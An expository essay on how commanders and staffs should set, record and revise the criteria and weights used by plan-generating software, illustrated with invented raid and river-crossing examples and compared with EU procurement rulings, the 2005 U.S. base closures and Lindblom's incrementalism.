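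For a commander who is unsure of the weights, the best starting point seems to be giving the software the criteria, ranges and limits but not the weights, because a wrong weight could hide some plans. A commander who has good reason to trust the weights, or only minutes to decide, gains more by entering them. No published experiment with commanders appears to have compared the three arrangements.

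### Preferences before, after and during the search

Researchers in multi-objective optimization, the mathematics of choosing when goals conflict, classify methods by when the decision-maker states preferences. In a priori methods, the decision-maker states them before the search, for example by giving the software weights. In a posteriori methods, the software first finds a set of efficient options, and the decision-maker then chooses among them. In interactive methods, the decision-maker repeatedly reacts to a few options and the software searches again.

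The classification depends on when the search uses the preferences, which can be later than when the commander forms them. A commander can write down weights on Monday, let the software search without them on Tuesday and apply them on Wednesday. This counts as an a posteriori method, even though the commander committed to the weights before the search.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a U.S. Army vision of future headquarters, describes an interactive method in which staff would look at proposed plans, raise the weight on capturing an enemy asset or penalise danger to personnel, and rate several plans to teach the system which features they prefer. The evaluators in the COA-GPT test also gave feedback after seeing a plan, but as instructions, such as to send the aircraft directly against the enemy's aviation unit. The plans improved, but the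 tool did not learn how much the evaluators valued each objective. An interactive method can help people who don't yet know their priorities, but it also lets a favourite plan influence those priorities.

### Plans a weighted sum never picks

Many a priori methods, and some a posteriori ones, combine the criteria in a weighted sum, which has a limit that better weights can't remove. Suppose there is a fourth efficient plan for the raid, E, with an expected loss of half an aircraft and 40 missiles used. The table shows each plan's weighted sum in missiles, depending on how many missiles an aircraft is worth.

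| Plan | Aircraft lost | Missiles spent | Cost at 10 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 32 | Cost at 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | **50** |
| E | 0.5 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 56 | 62 |
| B | 1 | 18 | **28** | **38** | **50** | 62 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 74 | 98 |

E never ranks first, whatever an aircraft is worth in missiles, because it ranks above A only if an aircraft is worth fewer than 20 missiles and above B only if it is worth more than 44. Yet no plan beats E on both criteria, and a commander could reasonably want it. E loses half as many aircraft as B and, unlike A, keeps ten of the 50 missiles for a second raid.

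A graph of aircraft lost against missiles spent shows why no exchange rate would select E. The best plans lie towards the lower left. Plans with the same weighted total of aircraft and missiles lie on a straight line, and the exchange rate sets its slope. Choosing the plan with the lowest total means sliding that line out from the lower left corner until it touches a plan. E lies beyond the line that joins A and B, so the sliding line reaches A or B before E, whatever its slope.

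Software that tries a thousand different weights and reports the winning plans will therefore always miss E, although the long list may look like a complete set of good plans. There are two common ways around this. The first is to minimise one criterion while keeping the others within limits. For example, if the software looks for the plan that uses the fewest missiles while losing no more than half an aircraft, it finds E. By repeating the search with different limits, it can find every efficient plan.

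The commander can also replace the straight-line scores with a curve. Suppose the last ten missiles matter three times as much as the others because they are the reserve for a second raid. If an aircraft counts as 50 ordinary missiles, the totals are now 70 for A, 68 for B and 65 for E, so E, with the lowest total, is best. The additive model can therefore pick E, but only if someone finds out before the search that the commander values the reserve so highly.

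### What happens to objectives nobody entered

The main risk of giving fixed criteria to a generator that optimises them is that it will sacrifice anything they omit whenever doing so improves the total. Suppose bombing a power station first would blind a radar and save three of Plan B's missiles. This lowers the total from 28 to 25, so the new plan replaces B. If the station also powers a hospital and nobody entered a criterion for civilian harm, the calculation leaves out the hospital's loss of power, and the software would choose the new plan even if it saved only one missile.

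The lists of criteria given to such systems are likely to have gaps, since people forget many of their objectives. An omission does less damage when the staff use the criteria only to judge finished plans. Some of those plans may harm the hospital by chance, but nobody has searched thousands of variants for small gains at the hospital's expense.

How much the commander needs to state also depends on the type of software. A numerical optimiser has only the information about hospitals that someone enters. A current language model has learned from human writing that hospitals matter, and would probably avoid the power station or at least mention the problem. It is less likely to guess a priority that only this commander has. If the commander wants to use the captured runway next week and hasn't told anyone, a plan that craters it will still look good.

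Limits can prevent the worst outcomes, such as cutting power to a hospital. But an optimiser tends to use up whatever a limit allows. If the limit is 200 homes without power, and cutting power to each extra home saves a little on missiles, the plan will probably cut power to 200. The commander can set a weight as well as a limit, so that each home losing power counts against a plan even when the total is below 200.

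The staff can also look for sacrifices directly by comparing the software's plan with one that officers drafted and listing every consequence that differs, whether or not a criterion covers it. In the example, the list would include the bombed power station, and someone would ask what else the station supplies. This takes time, so it may be practical only for the one or two plans the commander is seriously considering.

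### Turning written intent into a measure

Commanders usually state their priorities in sentences, but a generator that scores plans by calculation needs numbers. Without a tool to convert the commander's intent, someone has to program it by hand. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) built such a tool in *How a machine can understand the command intent*. The commander writes the intent in free text, and the tool extracts the relevant information and shows the commander its interpretation. The researchers call this a back brief, after the practice of having subordinates explain an order back to their commander. The tool then produces a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate, so that a future system could test many plans in a simulated war game and score each against the intent.

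Platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade who tried the tool were pleasantly surprised by how well it captured their intent, and they appreciated the feedback. Their reaction suggests that the back brief looked right to them, but a measure can match the wording of a commander's intent and still rank plans differently than the commander would.

Suppose the battalion commander at the river writes, "Delay the enemy for as long as possible while keeping the battalion able to fight." Software could treat "keeping the battalion able to fight" as a minimum requirement, a tie-breaker or a second criterion with its own weight. The plans and numbers below are invented.

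| Plan | Hours of delay | Vehicles still working |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 55% |
| Y | 8 | 75% |
| Z | 6 | 90% |

If "able to fight" means at least 70% of vehicles, Y wins because it gives the longest delay among the plans that meet that minimum. If vehicles matter only for breaking ties on delay, X wins. If both criteria have equal weight and are scored on ranges of 2 to 12 hours and 50% to 100% of vehicles, Z wins with 0.60, ahead of Y with 0.55 and X with 0.45. All three readings are reasonable, and a better language model couldn't determine which one is intended because the sentence doesn't include that information.

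The commander has to confirm the translation, and reading a summary isn't enough, because "Delay the enemy, preserve combat power" fits all three readings. The staff should show the commander the three outcomes, without any plans attached, and ask which is best. If the commander picks Y, the staff should ask whether two more hours would justify going down to 65% of vehicles. If so, the 70% was not a firm minimum.

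The units also need confirming, since "able to fight" could refer to vehicles, soldiers or ammunition. The U.S. services' joint manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2026), now has an appendix on measures of performance, which show whether a unit carried out its task, and measures of effectiveness, which show whether the task had the intended result. If software turns "suppress the air defences" into the number of missiles that hit radars, it measures performance, and the generator will favour plans that hit radars the enemy has already switched off. The number of hours the radars stay silent would be closer to what the commander wants.

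The commander should confirm the measure before the software produces any plans, because after seeing an attractive plan it is easy to approve whichever reading of the intent ranked it first. The staff should save the confirmed formula with the text of the intent. Software that translates the intent again after every edit could turn a minimum requirement into a tie-breaker without anyone noticing.

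## Changing criteria after the options appear

A commander who has confirmed every measure may still notice something missing from the list when reading the finished plans. Forbidding changes would force the commander to choose by a list they know is incomplete. But if the commander can change it at will, writing the list early achieves little, because anyone who likes a plan can add whatever makes it win. A workable rule allows changes as long as they are made openly.

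### A runway nobody mentioned

In the raid, the software returns Plans A, B and C, and B leads C by 0.85 to 0.83. The commander reads the target lists and sees that B would wreck most of the runway. Ground forces are due to capture the airfield soon afterwards, and the division wants to fly supplies into it. Nobody mentioned keeping the runway usable when the staff listed objectives, which is unsurprising because people overlook many of their objectives.

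The staff add a third criterion, the days of repair needed before transport aircraft can land, on a range from 30 to 0. The commander gives it a weight of 0.2, and the staff multiply the two old weights by 0.8 so that all three add up to 1. These figures are also invented.

| Plan | Aircraft lost | Missiles spent | Days of repair | Runway score | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
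| A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 18 | 24 | 0.2 | **0.85** | 0.72 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.83 | **0.79** |

The winner changes from B to C. A weight of 0.2 makes 30 days of repairs worth three aircraft, or 30 missiles, but a far smaller weight would also change the winner. B and C tie at 0.04, where the 30 days are worth only five missiles. Above that, C leads until the 30 days are worth 50 missiles, when A overtakes it. The commander can therefore be vague about the weight, but has to decide whether the runway belongs on the list.

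B's lead was so small that almost any new criterion on which C did clearly better would have put C ahead, as preparation time did in the earlier example. An officer who had wanted C all along could have produced the same table.

The staff can make room for the new weight of 0.2 by multiplying both old weights by 0.8, which keeps an aircraft worth 10 missiles. If they took the whole 0.2 from the aircraft criterion instead, an aircraft would be worth only 7 missiles, and C's lead over B would grow from 0.07 to 0.09. That would also change the trade-off between aircraft and missiles, which would need its own reason.

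### Telling learning from rationalization

The staff can't know the commander's motives, but they can make rationalization more difficult and easier to spot. They start by saving a timestamped record of the original criteria, ranges and weights before anyone opens the software's output. They need this record to tell later what changed.

Anyone who wants to add a criterion after the options appear should write down a reason that doesn't name an option, such as "The division needs to land transport aircraft within a month" rather than "Plan C does less damage to the runway." The division can then confirm or deny that need without knowing which plan the need favours. The wording alone is weak evidence, because a fluent officer or a language model can present any plan's advantage as a general requirement. Most of the protection against this comes from checking the need with someone who has no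 stake in the plans.

Some discoveries don't call for a new criterion. If the commander learns that option C's route passes a previously unknown radar, the staff should raise the forecast of C's losses and leave the criteria and weights unchanged.

The staff must also score every option on the new criterion, not just the two in contention. Here A gets 1.0 for the runway and C only 0.6, so an officer who praises C for sparing the runway has to explain why the same reason doesn't favor A even more. The staff must also reconsider plans that the software discarded earlier, since some may have lost only because the criteria left out repairs.

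When the criteria change, the best response is often a new plan. Suppose the software searches again with the runway included and finds a version of B that hits the fuel store instead. It loses one aircraft, uses 20 missiles and leaves six days of repairs. It scores 0.83, compared with 0.79 for C. A staff that only rescored the old plans would have chosen C and needlessly lost a second aircraft.

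Finally, the commander sees the ranking under both the old and the new criteria. B ranks first under the old criteria and C under the new ones, so the choice between them depends on the runway, and a reviewer at division can argue about that directly. The record should include criteria that people proposed and the staff rejected. Otherwise someone can try five new criteria, keep the two that help C and present only those.

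The staff can also ask one deputy who hasn't seen the software's recommendation to read the same plans in a different order and name any criteria missing from the list. If the deputy also mentions the runway, the commander probably learned something from the plans. If only people who saw the recommendation mention it, the staff have a reason to examine the new criterion more closely, although one observant person can be right about something others missed.

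Sometimes a commander prefers option C but can't say why, and Thunholm thought this could be legitimate. The commander can then choose C, leave the criteria and scores as they are, and record that the choice went against the ranking. This is more honest than inventing a criterion to justify the choice. If commanders often overrule the ranking in the same direction, the headquarters also learns that its usual criteria miss something.

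### Buyers who must announce their weights

Public buyers in the European Union work under a stricter version of these rules, and losing bidders can take them to court. *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires a buyer who considers more than price to state the relative weight of each criterion in the procurement documents. The weight can be a range with a limited spread. If weighting isn't possible for objective reasons, the buyer must list the criteria in decreasing order of importance. A parallel rule for defence purchases, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 47 Contract award criteria*, imposes the same duty and includes interoperability and security of supply among the possible criteria.

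The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *TNS Dimarso* (2016) concerns a buyer that published its weights but may still have changed their effect. In 2012 the Flemish Region of Belgium invited bids for a large housing survey, with 50 points out of 100 for quality and 50 for price. Its committee rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low. Three of the four bids were rated high, so price alone decided among them, and Ipsos won at €913,570. The fourth bid was the cheapest, at about €843,000, but its low rating put it last. Dimarso, the most expensive of the three bidders rated high, sued.

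The judges held that a buyer need not publish its scoring method, but the method must not alter the published weights. They thought the Flemish procedure could have given price decisive weight, and left the Belgian court to decide whether it had. In *Should evaluation committees Be Banned From Using 'soft quality metrics'*, Sanchez-Graells quotes the court's adviser summarising Dimarso's complaint that price alone could eliminate three of the four bids.

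Staffs can do the same thing without noticing. If they rate aircraft losses as "acceptable" for all three raid plans, the choice depends only on missiles and C wins, even though aircraft still carry two-thirds of the weight. An officer who wants C can therefore get it without changing the weights. To prevent this, the commander has to set the scoring scale at the same time as the weights. The judgment comes close to requiring this. In principle, a buyer may not choose its scoring method after opening the bids, unless it can show that choosing earlier was impossible.

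Rules about criteria work better against some kinds of favouritism than others. Sanchez-Graells's *Tender evaluation & risk of illegally introducing new award criteria via comments* describes a later dispute in which a losing consortium argued that the evaluators' comments revealed unannounced criteria. The judges disagreed, finding that remarks about missing examples and details were part of assessing the published criteria. The buyer had said in its defence that it awarded points for each criterion only after evaluating the whole bid. This is legal, but it lets an overall impression determine the individual scores, much as the Army officers' subjective scores in 1992 always favoured the plan they chose.

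The *Dimarso* judgment also restates when a buyer may set weights for sub-criteria after the deadline for bids. The weights must not change the published criteria, contain anything that would have affected how bidders prepared their bids, or rest on anything likely to discriminate against one of them. The runway would fail this test, because planners who had known about it would have aimed B's weapons elsewhere. Marking B down without letting them redraft it would be unfair to B and wasteful.

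British law goes further and lets buyers refine the criteria themselves. The Procurement Act 2023 (*Award of public contracts and procedures*) allows this in a "competitive flexible procedure" and lets buyers adjust the criteria's relative importance as a result. The buyer must have said in the tender documents that it might do so, must finish before inviting final bids, and must republish anything it changes. It may not make a refinement that would have let an eliminated supplier through an earlier round.

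Most of this carries over to a headquarters. The staff could treat the software's first batch of plans as sketches, revise the criteria once, and then have it generate the batch from which the commander will choose. NATO's second look at the criteria comes at about the right moment. The ban on criteria changes that would have saved an eliminated supplier protects a company that spent money on a bid. Plans have no bidders to protect, so the staff can bring back a discarded plan that the revised criteria would have kept.

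Buyers may soon have less freedom to set weights. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the 2014 directives. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, quality would generally have to count for at least 30% of the score, rising to 50% for labour-intensive contracts. The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, and would apply two years after entering into force. A minimum weight would not fix the fault in the Flemish case, because 30% for quality changes little if nearly every bid gets the same quality score.

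### Closing bases by rule

The 2005 round of U.S. military base closures was bound in a comparable way. Congress ordered the round in 2001. It also defined the selection criteria in law, which required the Secretary of Defense to put military value ahead of cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. An independent commission reviewed the Pentagon's list, and the president and Congress then had to accept or reject it whole, so nobody could bargain over individual bases at the end.

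The Army scored its installations with the kind of model a commander would use for the raid. Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell (2006), in *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)*, describe a way of setting weights that considers how much a criterion varies as well as how important it is, since weighting by importance alone is a mistake. The Army's recommendations started from these scores, and the BRAC commission accepted 95% of them. The commission worked from the same criteria, so its agreement is better evidence that the Army applied the criteria consistently than that the criteria were right.

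Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the process from October 2003. GAO's *Military Bases* (2005) judged it "generally logical, reasoned, and well documented" and found that the services and joint groups had kept to the military value criteria. Audit agencies inside the Pentagon had also checked the data. The auditors' complaints concerned what happened around the criteria:

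- Officials often cited "transformation" in support of a proposal, but nobody had defined it well or agreed on what it required.
- Senior leaders deleted or substantially revised some proposals late in the process.
- Many of the forecast savings rested on untested assumptions. Nearly half of the yearly savings came from eliminating jobs held by military personnel, whom the Pentagon planned to move to other work.

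The late changes don't prove bad faith, since senior leaders had the authority to make them and may have had good reasons. But a goal as loose as "transformation" can support almost any proposal, much as "flexibility" can in a staff's decision matrix. The forecasts were a bigger problem than the criteria. GAO reported that by 2012 the cost of carrying out the closures had grown 67%, from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion.

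*Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, attributes the overrun to the rule that ranked cost and savings below military value. The later audit attributes it to the Pentagon's additional goals of transforming the force and getting the services to work together, which produced recommendations of unprecedented scope and complexity. The two explanations are compatible, since a rule that put cost second would have done little to stop expensive moves made for other goals. In either case, people could follow the criteria faithfully and still end up with costs that Congress disliked. Congress has not authorised another round since.

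The closures also show that criteria are safer to revise between rounds. GAO noted in another 2005 report that the 2005 criteria largely followed those of earlier rounds but were more specific. They also added needs such as homeland defence. Congress and the Pentagon could make these changes before anyone had proposed a base for the new round. A headquarters can likewise revise its criteria after each operation, once the old plans no longer matter and before new ones exist. However, the commission's draft legislation for future rounds would have repealed the criteria fixed in law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*.

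### The case for working out goals and plans together

Some people don't think the first list of criteria deserves special respect. The classic argument comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagines an administrator setting policy on inflation. The textbook method is to rank every relevant value, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, list every possible policy, and pick the one that achieves the most. The alternative is to settle on a simple goal such as keeping prices level, allow for one or two others such as full employment, and ignore the rest for now.

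In this second method, choosing goals and analysing actions are "closely intertwined", according to the comparison on the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* course page. Administrators compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. According to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, Lindblom thought they really worked this way, partly because busy officials lack the time and resources for full analysis.

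The effort that full analysis takes is a weaker objection for a commander, who needs a handful of criteria for one mission and not the values of a whole society. The point about goals and actions is harder to answer. Someone who compares Plans B and C directly needs no ranges or weights. Compared with B, C loses one more aircraft but saves eight missiles and leaves the runway usable twelve days sooner. An air commander can judge whether those gains are worth another aircraft, probably with more confidence than they could answer an abstract question about 30 days of repairs. If people form their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, a question about real differences may produce more useful preferences.

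Lindblom's example differs from a raid in two ways. An official who sets prices slightly wrong can adjust the policy later, but a commander can't fly the raid again with better weights. The official also has an existing policy to start from. A commander facing a new mission may have only the software's first recommendation, and small changes will tend to leave the plan close to it.

Direct comparison also exposes the commander to the influences that early criteria are meant to keep out, such as the order in which the plans are presented. The staff can reduce this by asking the commander to choose between two sets of results, without giving the plans' names or the recommendation.

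Lindblom's supporters could accept the dated record, the written reasons and the double ranking, because none of these requires anyone to believe that the first weights were truer than later ones. They would object to a rule that keeps the old weights by default. Such a rule seems too strict for a new objective like the runway, once the division has confirmed the need. It is more defensible when the commander wants to change the weight on aircraft but has learned no new fact, since a commander who already favoured one plan would do the same. Preferences that shift during a choice tend to drift back, as they did in Dan Simon's experiments, so the staff could take the plans off the wall, wait as long as time allows, and ask again how many missiles an aircraft is worth. If the commander still gives the new figure, they should use it.

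### What a hurried staff can keep

The Pentagon had years to prepare its base closure recommendations but still approved many of them in the final weeks, which left auditors little time to examine them individually. A battalion staff may have only an afternoon to prepare a decision. No study seems to have measured how long it takes to keep a record of criteria, but most of the effort goes into weights and scales, which a staff can simplify.

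European law suggests two ways to do it. The commander can give a range for a weight instead of a single number. On the raid's original criteria, B wins whenever the weight on aircraft is between 0.62 and 0.86, so a range of 0.65 to 0.8 is precise enough to choose it. Or the commander can rank the criteria and leave the weights to the SMARTER formula. With aircraft first, missiles second and the runway last, the totals are 0.72 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.80 for C, so C still wins, though by less.

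The shortest useful record is a few lines, written before the software's plans arrive, that list the criteria in order, the best and worst level of each, and the time of writing. A criterion added later needs one more line giving the reason, and a spreadsheet can show the rankings with and without it at no extra effort. Rerunning the software's search with the new criterion also takes little work. Telephoning the division to ask whether it really needs the runway takes longer, but it is more useful than adding a second decimal place to the weights.

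A hurried staff also needs a deadline for changing the criteria, such as when it orders the final batch of plans. Without one, the last person to brief the commander can reopen the list. After the deadline, the commander can still overrule the ranking, as long as the record shows it.
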